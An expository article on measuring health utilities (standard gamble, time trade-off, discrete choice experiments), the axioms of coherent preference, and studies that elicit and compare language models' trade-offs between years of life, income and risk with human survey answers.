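# Do language models hold coherent trade-offs between longevity, quality of life and risk?

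## How the value of longer life, better health and lower risk is measured

Many medical decisions involve trade-offs between length of life, quality of life and the risk of dying sooner. Health economists and decision analysts measure these trade-offs by asking people to choose between imagined lives. Researchers have recently started asking similar questions of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Patients and doctors can ask these systems about real decisions, so it matters whether their answers are consistent with each other.

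Suppose a surgeon offers a patient an operation. Without it, she can expect about eight more years with mild symptoms. With it, she can expect twelve, but five in a hundred patients die during the operation, and the survivors live with lasting pain and tiredness. The medical facts alone do not settle her choice, because another patient with the same facts might reasonably choose differently. *Unlocking Patient Preferences*, a commentary on the use of preference surveys in clinics, attributes this to differences in how people value benefits, risks and side effects.

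Analysts compare such options with the help of utility, a number standing for how good an outcome is to a chooser, so that the numbers predict the choices. For health the scale has two fixed points. Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, give the usual convention: being dead scores 0, perfect health scores 1, and equal steps count equally, so that a gain from 0.2 to 0.4 is worth as much as a gain from 0.6 to 0.8. Multiplying years by utility gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer time in worse health that the chooser finds equally good. If the patient's utility is 0.9 with her present symptoms and would be 0.7 after the operation, the calculation takes two lines:

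No operation: 8 years × 0.9 = 7.2 QALYs

Operation: 0.95 × 12 years × 0.7 = 7.98 QALYs

The operation comes out ahead. But if she minds the pain more, and her utility afterwards would be 0.6, its total drops to 6.84 and the advice reverses. Most of the work in this field goes into measuring such utilities, for example whether hers is 0.7 or 0.6. The calculation also assumes that a 5% risk of death reduces the expected total by exactly 5%, which a cautious patient need not accept.

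### The standard gamble

In a standard gamble, the respondent chooses between living in some health state for certain and taking a gamble that ends in either full health or immediate death. The researcher varies the chance of full health, *p*, until the respondent finds the two options equally good. Full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, so the gamble is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, and the health state must have the same utility. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* gives the example of a person who is indifferent when the chance of the better outcome is 0.8. That person would accept at most a one-in-five risk of death to be rid of the illness, so the illness has a utility of 0.8.

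Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025), in *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, put standard gambles to 302 UK adults online. Respondents chose between the certainty of ten years with seizures of the kind that brain tumours cause and a gamble that would bring either ten years of perfect health or a painless death within a week. They made this choice eleven times in one table, as the chance of death fell from 100% to 0% in steps of ten points. The average utility was 0.504 for having one seizure a year while staying aware, and 0.337 for having at least one a week that impairs awareness.

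Weighing a single day's seizure against death makes little sense, so Robinson and colleagues used a "chained" gamble for short episodes. Its bad outcome is a poor health state, called the anchor, whose utility *a* comes from an ordinary standard gamble. If a person is indifferent between the episode and a gamble with probability *p* of the good outcome, the episode has utility *p* + (1 − *p*)*a*. For example, *a* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.4 give 0.58. The average utilities for three types of seizure were between 0.522 and 0.607, with standard deviations of almost 0.4, so people disagreed widely about the same description.

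### The time trade-off

In the time trade-off, the respondent gives up years of life for better health, with no gamble involved. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013) gives a script in which Life A starts as ten years in full health followed by death, and Life B is ten years with certain health problems followed by death. The interviewer shortens Life A, and lengthens it again if the respondent switches, until the two lives seem about the same to the respondent. If that happens when Life A lasts *t* years, the health state in Life B has a utility of *t*/10. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a respondent for whom five healthy years are as good as ten years with the problems, so the utility is 5/10, or 0.5. Dividing in this way assumes that people give up the same share of their time whatever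 the total, so this respondent would also give up ten years out of twenty.

Some respondents trade away all ten years of Life A and would still rather not live Life B. For them the state is worse than being dead, so its utility is negative and each year spent in it lowers the QALY total. To measure how negative it is, the interviewer gives the respondent more time to trade. Life B is now ten years in full health followed by ten years in the bad state, and Life A is *t* healthy years, where *t* is at most ten. If the respondent is indifferent between the two lives, 10 + 10*V* = *t*, where *V* is the utility of the state, so *V* = (*t* − 10)/10. A respondent who finds five healthy years as good as the whole of Life B gives the state a utility of −0.5. The lowest possible value is −1, given by someone who would rather die now than live Life B, even with its ten healthy years at the start.

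This extension adds the assumption that ten good years beforehand do not change how bad the later years are. The question is also hard to answer well. Janssen and colleagues report that in an earlier online study of 6,222 Dutch respondents, over 60% of answers came after four steps or fewer, and many people rated even mild states as no better than death. Offering more healthy time at the start led people to trade more of it away. The EuroQol Group, the research network behind these surveys, responded by using trained interviewers and adding the extra ten years only for states worse than dead.

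### The discrete choice experiment

In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose between pairs of options that differ in several attributes, rather than looking for a point of indifference. The researcher then estimates the weight of each attribute from many such choices. Norman, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *United Kingdom value set for the functional assessment of cancer therapy*, showed 2,054 UK adults 16 pairs each. Every option combined a length of survival (1, 2, 5 or 10 years) with levels of eight problems common in cancer, including pain, nausea, fatigue and worry. Respondents picked the option in each pair that they would prefer to live with until death.

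The analysis uses a random utility model, in which choices follow utility plus noise, so people choose less consistently when two options are close. Each year in full health adds α to an option's utility, and each year with a health problem subtracts β. Both amounts depend on how noisy the choices are, so the analysis uses their ratio, β/α, which is the share of a healthy year's value lost to each year with the problem. A patient who is "somewhat" tired and "somewhat" worried about getting worse, with no other problems, loses 0.047 and 0.002 respectively, so her health state has a utility of 1 − 0.047 − 0.002 = 0.951. The worst state in this system has a utility of −0.402.

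Choice tasks can place health states between death and full health only if survival is one of the attributes. Tasks without durations, which Devlin and colleagues also ran, show only how health states compare with one another.

### What people in the UK answered

The most important recent human measurement uses the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire covering mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels of severity, giving 3,125 possible health states. A value set lists the utility of every state. For *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults across the four nations of the UK, nine in ten of them by video, using the time trade-off. Each participant valued ten states. Together they valued 102, and a statistical model estimated the utilities of the rest. The worst state has a utility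 of −0.567, which Rowen and colleagues regard as comparable to the −0.594 in the older UK set, based on 1990s interviews with a three-level version of the questionnaire.

Value sets that agree at the bottom of the scale can still differ widely higher up. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, recalculated 39 decisions by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. In most cases the new values are higher and closer together, so extra years of life count for more and improvements in health count for less. Estimated QALY gains rose by an average of 12.5% for cancer treatments and fell by 37.5% for non-cancer treatments that improve life without lengthening it. NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new set, according to *NICE has updated how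 it values quality of life* (2026), a briefing from ABPI, the drug industry's trade association.

Human values therefore vary between studies and don't provide a fixed standard for judging a language model. The 2017 study by Devlin and colleagues also used ten time trade-offs per person, though it covered only England, added choice tasks and used a different statistical model. In that study, the worst state had a value of −0.285, half as far below zero as the new figure. The valuation method also affects the results. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) note in *QALYs without bias?* that the standard gamble and the time trade-off typically give different utilities for the same state.

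Researchers also clean up human answers. Rowen and colleagues left out values that participants said they would reconsider. The online table that Robinson and colleagues used prevented respondents from switching back and forth between the options. Norman and colleagues merged two severity levels of a problem when the more severe level had a smaller estimated loss than the milder one. Comparing a model's raw answers with a published value set therefore means comparing them with cleaned data.

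Nobody in these interviews loses a year of life, so their answers may differ from the choices they would make if the stakes were real. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2026), in *Hypothetical Bias in the SG and TTO*, tested whether people answer differently when they are rewarded for honesty. They ran the standard gamble and the time trade-off with and without a "Bayesian truth serum", a scoring rule that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Under certain assumptions, this makes the truth the best reply. The incentive changed neither individual choices nor average values among 498 Dutch students and 1,298 American adults. The researchers also gave the American sample a default answer, to create a bias that the incentive could correct. The default shifted answers in the time trade-off but not in the standard gamble.

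The result supports the routine use of hypothetical questions. It is weaker evidence about real treatment decisions, because being rewarded for honesty is very different from facing a real risk of death, and because, as Baillon and colleagues concede, it is hard to explain to respondents why this rule rewards truthful answers. Manski and Mullahy add that survey questions usually leave out information that people would have when making the actual choice. The result also does not carry over to language models, which have no years of life to give up.

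### Putting the questions to a language model

Researchers most often use a forced choice, a prompt that makes the model pick one of two options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe two states of the world, ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and tell the model to reply only with "A" or "B". Their outcomes are general, such as receiving a pet parrot, but the same prompt could compare two medical histories.

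A single reply is not enough to establish a language model's preference. Models usually generate text by drawing each word from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce "A" on one run and "B" on the next. Mazeika and colleagues therefore sample repeatedly and record how often the model picks each option. They also swap the order of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would score 50% for each outcome. This prevents a habit of picking the first option from being mistaken for a preference, but the average can't distinguish that habit from indifference.

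To turn these frequencies into utilities, they give every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and assume that the noise follows a normal distribution. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the recorded choices. For a language model, "preference" in this sense means a stable tendency in its answers, and implies nothing about whether it wants anything.

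Forced choices can also yield an exchange rate, meaning how much of one good a chooser gives up for a unit of another. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) estimates how much money an hour of saved travel time is worth to a model. The researchers asked the model questions covering every combination of the chosen times and costs, then estimated the value from its choices. The procedure would be close to Norman and colleagues' discrete choice experiment if it used years of life instead of travel time.

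A quicker method is to ask directly how many years in full health are as good as ten years with a given condition. An answer of seven gives a utility of 0.7. Researchers can also ask about priorities in general terms, such as how much weight quality of life deserves against length of life. Health economists call any answer to a hypothetical question a stated preference, including a choice between Life A and Life B. But *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses the term only for the principles a model gives when asked in general terms, and calls the model's choices in concrete scenarios revealed preferences.

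Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate thinking before answering. A forced choice captures an immediate reply when this mode is off, but when it is on, the model may write out a QALY calculation like the one above and follow the result, so the two settings can measure different things. *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on the task of reproducing people's answers to survey questions about home energy choices.

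### Preferring, recommending and predicting

Stating a preference, giving advice and reproducing people's answers are different tasks. In the case of the patient with the operation, a researcher can ask the model which of her two possible futures it would prefer, what she ought to do, or what a woman of her age and background would probably choose.

Researchers can check whether a model's predictions are correct. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which tests models as stand-ins for survey respondents, scores their predictions against real people's answers and against a simple table of what people with the same demographics usually say. A recommendation should fit both the medical facts and the patient's own values, so a model that recommended an operation to every patient would be giving some of them bad advice, even if its answers were steady. When a model only states a preference, there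 is no such outside standard, and researchers can check only whether the preference is consistent with the model's others.

The perspective of a question affects people's answers too. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the British health economics research organisation OHE, notes that value sets are based on questions about one's own health. When asked instead how the health service should treat people at the end of life, many respondents put quality of life ahead of longer survival, whereas the new value set tends to favour treatments that extend life. OHE does not consider these results contradictory, because the questions are different.

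Experiments sometimes deliberately ask a model for a preference and treat its answer as a prediction. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked each to choose the life they would prefer for themselves. They then tested how well the model's choices predicted the people's. A model could do well on this test and still give poor advice to a patient with unusual values.

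## What makes a set of trade-offs coherent

A set of answers to questions about life and health is incoherent when no single way of valuing the outcomes could have produced them all. A single answer, such as being willing to give up nine years out of ten to be free of migraine, can be unusual but not incoherent. Decision theorists divide coherence into separate conditions, and a person or a language model can meet some of them and fail others.

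### The conditions

A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or finds them equally good. Suppose a patient with throat cancer must choose between a treatment that will take away her voice and one that will take away her ability to swallow. If she thinks neither outcome is better, but also denies that they are equally good, her preferences are incomplete. Manski and Mullahy mention a related concern that people may have no well-defined utilities for very poor health states.

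Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Sensible rules of thumb can violate this. Suppose a patient compares three lives: ten years with severe pain, nine with moderate pain and eight with mild pain. She ignores a difference of one step in pain and chooses the longer life, but when the difference is two steps, she chooses the life with less pain. She then prefers ten years to nine and nine to eight, but she prefers eight years to ten.

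Monotonicity means that improving an option never makes a person less likely to choose it. A patient violates it by accepting an operation with a 95% chance of survival but refusing the same operation at 97%. Milder violations are common. In the experiment by Lipman and colleagues, 29 of 97 Dutch students valued some health state below another that was worse in at least one respect and better in none.

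The words "in the respect that makes it good" matter for length of life. Stalmeier, Bezembinder and Wakker (1997), in *Preference Reversals*, asked 48 women at a Dutch university whether they would rather live 25 or 50 years with breast cancer that had spread. The 34 who chose 25 saw the later years in that state as bad, so their choice was not a violation.

Continuity and independence are conditions on preferences between gambles. Continuity holds if, whenever a person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is as good to them as B. The standard gamble relies on continuity because it is used to find the probability of A that makes the two equally good. Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* gives a medical exception. A patient will die within weeks unless he has surgery, which leads either to a long and happy life or to death on the operating table. He would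 rather have the few weeks than die at once, but he would accept the surgery at any chance of success, however small. So no probability of success would make the surgery and the few weeks equally good to him. Lehmann does not think such a patient is irrational.

Independence holds if a preference for A over B survives when the same chance of the same third outcome is mixed into both. Suppose a patient prefers drug A to drug B, then learns of a 50% chance that a scan will rule out both. She should still plan to take A if the scan allows it. If the possibility of a bad scan makes her switch to B, she violates independence.

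Two further conditions concern the questions rather than the options. Invariance to wording requires the same choice when the same facts are worded differently, and a violation is called a framing effect. For example, a patient who accepts an operation when told that 95 in 100 people survive it should also accept it when told that 5 in 100 die.

Procedure invariance requires that two valid ways of asking about the same trade-off give the same answer. Stalmeier and colleagues also put time trade-offs to the women who preferred 25 years with cancer to 50. Of the 33 who kept to that preference, 23 still equated the 50 years with more healthy years than the 25. In a second group, of high-school students, 14 of 17 did the same. Across both groups, the people who contradicted themselves equated 50 years with 27.2 healthy years on average, and 25 years with 13.9. Both figures are about 55% of the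 period, which suggests that people applied a fixed proportion without considering whether the longer life was better. When the researchers showed seven participants the contradiction, only one changed her answers, and not by enough to remove it.

Such reversals can arise from choices alone, as well as when researchers compare choices with numerical answers. *New evidence of preference reversals in health utility measurement* (2009) describes a choice-only reversal in two large Spanish samples that judged states of health after a stroke.

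### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence are enough to guarantee a utility function. If a person's preferences over gambles meet these four conditions, it is possible to give every outcome a number *U* such that the person prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The expected utility of a gamble with outcomes *o*₁ to *o*ₙ and probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ is

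*p*₁*U*(*o*₁) + *p*₂*U*(*o*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*U*(*o*ₙ)

A proof in Bonanno's game theory textbook (2015) turns every gamble into a standard gamble. Suppose a patient considers ten years with chronic pain exactly as good as an 80% chance of ten healthy years and a 20% chance of immediate death. Continuity guarantees that such a percentage exists. An operation offers her a 50% chance of ten healthy years, a 40% chance of ten years with the pain and a 10% chance of immediate death. By independence, she can replace the ten painful years with the equally good gamble. The operation then amounts to a 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.82 chance of ten healthy years, and otherwise death. Every other treatment reduces to one number in the same way, and she prefers the treatment with the highest number.

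Bonanno lists monotonicity, the condition that a higher chance of the best outcome is better, as a separate axiom. It follows from the other conditions if independence takes the stronger form given above. The utilities are unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, so health economists can set death at 0 and full health at 1.

The theorem does not prescribe an attitude to risk. Bonanno notes that whether to be cautious or bold is a matter of taste, which rationality cannot settle. A utility function is the analyst's summary of a ranking, so a person or a language model can have one without calculating anything. The four conditions do not include invariance to wording and procedure because the theorem starts from a single ranking of the options. If the ranking changes with how the question is asked, the theorem does not apply.

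### A worked example with three questions

Suppose a chooser answers two questions about life with back pain. In a time trade-off, the chooser judges ten years with the pain to be as good as seven healthy years. In a standard gamble, the chooser judges ten years with the pain to be as good as an 85% chance of ten healthy years and a 15% chance of immediate death. The usual calculation gives life with the pain a utility of 0.7 from the first answer and 0.85 from the second, which looks like a contradiction.

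It is a contradiction only if every year of life adds the same amount of utility. Let the utility of *T* years in a state of quality *q* be *q* × *T*ʳ, where full health has a *q* of 1. If *r* is less than 1, each further year adds less than the one before. The two answers now give

Time trade-off: 7ʳ = *q* × 10ʳ, so *q* = 0.7ʳ

Standard gamble: *q* × 10ʳ = 0.85 × 10ʳ, so *q* = 0.85

Both hold if 0.7ʳ = 0.85, which gives *r* = ln 0.85 / ln 0.7, or about 0.46. The chooser puts the quality of life with back pain at 0.85 and cares less about distant years than near ones, which is also why they would give up three years at the end of life.

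With two answers and two unknowns, a fit is no great achievement. A third question can test it, because *r* now has a definite value. How many healthy years for certain are as good as an even chance of ten healthy years or immediate death? The gamble has a utility of 0.5 × 10ʳ, so

*T* = 10 × 0.5^(1/*r*), or about 2.2 years

Someone for whom all years count equally would answer five. If this chooser says five, the formula is wrong, but the answers may still be coherent. On a scale where ten healthy years have a utility of 1, the three answers put seven years at 0.85 and five years at 0.5, so more years are still better. An answer of eight would be a contradiction, because it would put eight healthy years at 0.5, below the 0.85 for seven.

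Small errors in the first two answers change the prediction a lot. If the chooser's considered answers were 7.5 years and 80%, the third answer should be about 4.1 years. If they were 6.5 years and 90%, it should be about 0.6 years. This kind of test therefore needs repeated questions, and a third answer of three years would prove little by itself.

Lipman and colleagues found a gap of this kind in students. For twenty years with slight problems in walking and usual activities, the average utility was 0.75 from the standard gamble and 0.665 from the time trade-off. An *r* of about 0.7 would reconcile these averages, but it would have been the wrong explanation for these students. The researchers separately measured how each participant valued additional and lost years, and correcting the time trade-off for this alone widened the gap by lowering the time trade-off average to 0.611. The difference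 stopped being statistically significant only when they also corrected for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and for people's distorted sense of probabilities. The two averages were then 0.492 and 0.506.

### Telling incoherence from noise

Because answers vary from one occasion to the next, a contradiction between two single answers may be an accident. The random utility model, which treats each choice as utility plus noise, makes it possible to work out how many accidents to expect. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, use a common version of it for language models' choices between gambles. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing A over B is

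1 / (1 + e^−(*U*ₐ − *U*ᵦ))

where *U*ₐ and *U*ᵦ are the utilities of A and B. Suppose that treatment A has a utility one unit above B, and B one unit above C. The chooser picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. If a researcher asks each question once, the three answers form a circle in about one case in eight, although the utilities behind them are perfectly ordered. A count of circular answers therefore means little until it is compared with the number that noise would produce.

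Stochastic transitivity applies transitivity to how often a chooser picks one option over another. The weak form requires that if the chooser picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. The strong form adds that it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of the other two choices. The treatments above satisfy both forms. But if the chooser picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time in a large sample, no ordering of utilities can explain the answers, and more sampling will not change that.

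Strong stochastic transitivity is a less reliable test than the weak form. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models gives each outcome its own amount of noise. If C is a vaguely described outcome with very noisy utility, A may beat C less often than A beats B, even though C is the worst of the three. Weak stochastic transitivity always holds in that model, so a clear violation counts against any set of fixed utilities with this kind of noise.

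Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008), in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, warn that the random utility model's assumptions fail for some people when death is one of the options. Someone who would never choose death, however bad the alternative, is never close to undecided, so researchers cannot use that person's choices to locate zero on their scale.

### Repeatable answers, human answers and good values

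A model can give the same answers every time and still be incoherent. For example, it may prefer surgery to radiotherapy, radiotherapy to drugs and drugs to surgery on every run, which is circular. Conversely, a model that values two treatments almost equally may change its answer between runs because of noise, without breaking any condition for coherence.

Agreement with people does not show that a model's trade-offs are coherent either, since many of the people in these experiments contradicted themselves. Even a group of people with coherent preferences can have incoherent majority preferences. Suppose a third of patients rank three treatments A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A language model that reproduced these frequencies exactly would fail weak stochastic transitivity.

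Coherent preferences can still be terrible. A model that always preferred the shorter and more painful life would satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if it weighed gambles consistently. So would a model that valued one year of a rich patient's life as much as ten years of a poor patient's.

### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that passing such tests means much, because a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They are right when the set is small. Three options make three pairs, and someone who decides each pair by tossing a coin produces a consistent ranking six times out of eight. Manski and Mullahy similarly point out that an observed choice shows only that the chosen option was at least as good as the others on offer, so the rest of the ranking remains unknown.

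Consistency is much harder to achieve by luck when there are more options. Ten options make 45 pairs, and choosing by coin toss yields a consistent ranking only about once in ten million attempts. Researchers can also fit the utilities to some choices and use them to predict others, as in the third question of the worked example. The objection still holds if the analyst may redescribe outcomes after seeing the answers. A patient's circular choices stop being circular if "eight years with mild pain" counts as a different outcome depending on what else was available. Researchers therefore have to fix the description of the outcomes before the test.

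Independence has attracted a more serious challenge, because many thoughtful people reject it in practice. The French economist Maurice Allais raised the problem in the 1950s with gambles for money. Oliver (2003), in *A quantitative and qualitative test of the Allais paradox using health outcomes*, put a medical version to 38 staff of a health organisation in London. They had to imagine an illness that would kill them almost at once without treatment, and rated two pairs of treatments:

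| | Bold treatment | Cautious treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 10% chance of 18 healthy years, 89% chance of 12, 1% chance of immediate death | 12 healthy years for certain |
| Second pair | 10% chance of 18 healthy years, 90% chance of immediate death | 11% chance of 12 healthy years, 89% chance of immediate death |

The pairs differ only in an 89% chance shared by both options, which brings 12 healthy years in the first pair and death in the second. Independence requires people to prefer the bold option in both pairs or the cautious option in both. Seventeen participants switched, and 14 of them chose the certain 12 years in the first pair and the bold treatment in the second. Answers were noisy, since only 26 of the 38 participants gave the same answer when one of the questions was repeated. But if slips were equally likely in both pairs, about as many people should have switched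 in each direction.

Some participants explained that they would not risk a 1% chance of death when they could have 12 years for certain, but thought the difference between 10% and 11% too small to matter. Oliver regards this reasoning as seemingly rational. A defender of independence can reply that the difference is one percentage point in both pairs, so it is odd to treat it as decisive in one and negligible in the other.

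The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule that makes the switch rational. A person values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. Suppose this function squares the chance, and utility equals years of life. The bold treatment in the first pair is then worth 0.99² × 12 + 0.10² × 6, or about 11.8, which is less than the certain 12. In the second pair, the bold treatment is worth 0.10² × 18, or 0.18, which is more than the cautious treatment's 0.11² × 12, or about 0.15. A person with stable values who follows this fixed rule would therefore make the most common switch.

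Supporters of expected utility have several answers. One is the money-pump argument, that people who violate the axioms will accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Another relies on long-run averages. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) explains that over a long enough series of independent risks, maximising expected value almost certainly does better than any given alternative. This gives little reason to maximise expected value to a patient who faces one operation, but more to an adviser with thousands of patients, provided that gains to some can make up for losses to others.

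Judging a language model may not require settling this dispute, because the rival theories share a principle that Tarsney calls stochastic dominance. It holds that a given chance of a better outcome is preferable to the same chance of a worse one, other things being equal. Expected utility and Buchak's rule both respect this principle. Manski and Mullahy discuss a rule that compares gambles by their median outcome or some other quantile, and it respects a weak form of the principle. A model that prefers a 5% risk of death to a 3% risk, with everything else the same, violates all of these theories, while one that switches as Oliver's participants did violates only expected utility.

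Completeness is open to doubt because some options may be impossible to rank. Lehmann discusses a person who decides, after long thought, that a trip to Hawaii and a trip to Paris are equally good. If they were equal, the slightest improvement to one should make it the better choice, but adding a small consolation prize to a lottery for one of the trips hardly seems enough to decide between them. Similarly, the patient who must lose either her voice or her ability to swallow might remain undecided even if one outcome came with an extra week of life. Lehmann allows a rational person to ignore differences that are tiny next to what is at stake, and does not conclude that the trips are incomparable.

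Forced choices cannot show whether a model values two options equally or cannot compare them, because it has to pick one either way. A 50% split might reflect equal value, incomparability or a great deal of noise. Researchers can offer "neither is better" as an answer, or improve one option step by step to see how much it takes to shift the choice. Being unable to rank two treatments does not excuse ranking three others in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

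The QALY rests on assumptions that go well beyond the axioms. One is that people in a time trade-off would give up the same proportion of their remaining life for better health, however long they have left. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, list others, including that the value of a health state does not depend on how long it lasts, and that people are risk-neutral about length of life, so one extra year for certain is as good as an even chance of two extra years or none.

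Turner and colleagues say that studies of survival gambles consistently contradict risk neutrality, and that this may help to explain the gap between the standard gamble and the time trade-off. There is also evidence against the other assumptions. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) asked people in the UK to value life with osteoarthritis over ten years and over the rest of their expected lives. The utilities tended to be lower over the expected lifetime. The women who preferred 25 years with cancer to 50 are a more extreme case, because for them the state was bearable for a while and then worse than death.

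None of these people is necessarily irrational. The axioms do not require the assumptions, which are convenient because they let a health service compare very different treatments by multiplying years by quality and adding up the results. The formula in the worked example already drops neutrality about risk but keeps the constant proportion, so a chooser who gives up three years out of ten would give up six out of twenty. A chooser who gives up three out of ten but eight out of twenty breaks the constant proportion, yet both answers are what one would expect from someone who rates the quality of the state at 0.78 and counts each year of life about 8% less than the year before.

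## The rate at which models trade years of life for other goods

No published study appears to have given a language model a standard gamble or a time trade-off. The evidence comes from choices between options that differ in length of life and in other ways. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices* used treatments that varied in expected survival, health limitations and cost, but it had GPT-4 predict the choices of simulated cancer patients rather than make its own. The main source for the rate at which a model itself trades years of life for another good is Abdel Haq and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5.4 with a sample of Americans.

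### Choosing between whole lives

Each question in that study paired the stories of two completed lives, usually three to five paragraphs each. The researchers started from 28 template stories, half about women and half about men. One story is about Mia, a folk musician from Tennessee who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

They then varied the details at random. Age at death ranged from 60 to 90, and household income from two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical figure for the person's occupation. In a quarter of the pairs, one story included a sentence about hardship at work, such as stress or irregular hours. Because these details are random, if people pick Mia's life more often when she dies at 85 than at 65, the extra twenty years must be the reason.

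The study used 21,270 different scenarios. After excluding people who rushed or seemed to be using AI, the researchers had 29,748 human choices, and they weighted the remaining respondents to resemble the US adult population. GPT-5.4 received the same scenarios and was told to answer as an adult American. In one version it had to reply immediately with "A" or "B", and in the other it reasoned first. Neither people nor the model had to judge probabilities, so attitudes to risk did not affect the results.

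### How closely the model agrees with people

| | People | GPT-5.4, direct answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a random person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with own choice when asked again | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Share of answers that are in effect random | 30% | 9% | 6% |
| How often the model infers the majority's preference | – | 86% | 92% |

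Because each story is chosen about half the time, a correlation of 0.22 means that two people agree on 61% of scenarios. GPT-5.4 agrees with a given person on about 66% when it answers directly and 68% when it reasons, so its answer predicts that person's choice better than another person's answer would.

That does not mean the model knows people's preferences better than they do, since its answers are also less noisy. Abdel Haq and colleagues separate noise, disagreement and accuracy with a simple calculation. They assume that a respondent chooses at random with probability ν and otherwise follows a fixed preference. Two answers from the same respondent are then related only if both follow that preference, so

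correlation between repeated answers = (1 − ν)²

People saw one scenario again about four weeks later, and the correlation between their two answers was 0.49, which gives a ν of 0.30. If everyone had the same preferences, the correlation between two different people's answers would also be 0.49. It was only 0.22, which implies that people really do disagree. The researchers estimate that in the average scenario, 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% the other.

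With this much noise and disagreement, even a model whose preferences always matched the majority's would reach a correlation of only 0.38 with individual people when answering directly. GPT-5.4 reached 0.33, or 86% of that. The standard errors on the 86% and the 92% are about 12 percentage points, so the true figures could be 100% or well below 80%. The calculation also assumes that random answers are equally likely in every scenario, whereas in a random utility model most of them would occur when the options are almost equally attractive.

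Repeatable answers can still be incoherent, so finding out whether GPT-5.4 trades years of life at a steady rate requires looking at what influenced its choices.

### Years of life against income

The researchers estimated a weight for each detail they varied, which measures how much that detail changed the chance of choosing a story. They measured income and longevity in logarithms, so equal percentage changes count equally. Living to 66 instead of 60 counts as much as living to 88 instead of 80. The exchange rate is the weight on longevity divided by the weight on income, which is roughly the percentage of income a chooser would give up for a life 1% longer. Taking a ratio removes the effect of random answers, as in the discrete choice experiment on cancer.

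The published weights are multiples of the human ones, so a weight of 1 would match people exactly. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | GPT-5.4, direct answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.27 (0.10) | 0.89 (0.11) |
| Longevity | 1.84 (0.04) | 2.02 (0.04) |
| Hardship at work | 0.87 (0.13) | 1.56 (0.14) |
| Being the first story shown | −5.15 (0.18) | 1.68 (0.16) |

Dividing the second row by the first gives the model's exchange rate relative to people's:

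Direct answer: 1.84 / 1.27 = 1.45

After reasoning: 2.02 / 0.89 = 2.27

Suppose the typical respondent would give up 2% of an $80,000 income, or $1,600 a year, to live one year longer. GPT-5.4 would give up about $2,300 a year when answering directly and about $3,600 after reasoning.

Both comparisons with people are imprecise, largely because the human weight on income is uncertain. For the direct answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from just below the human rate to almost twice that rate, so the rate in these answers may match the human rate or be well above it. For the answers after reasoning, the interval runs from about 1.4 to 3.1 times the human rate, which excludes the human rate.

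These intervals overlap, but they include uncertainty about people, which does not matter when the model is compared with itself. The rate after reasoning is 1.57 times the direct rate, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 2.1 if the errors in the four weights are independent. GPT-5.4 therefore traded income for years of life at different rates in the two settings, on the same scenarios. About four-fifths of the difference comes from income, which counted for less after reasoning, and the rest comes from longevity.

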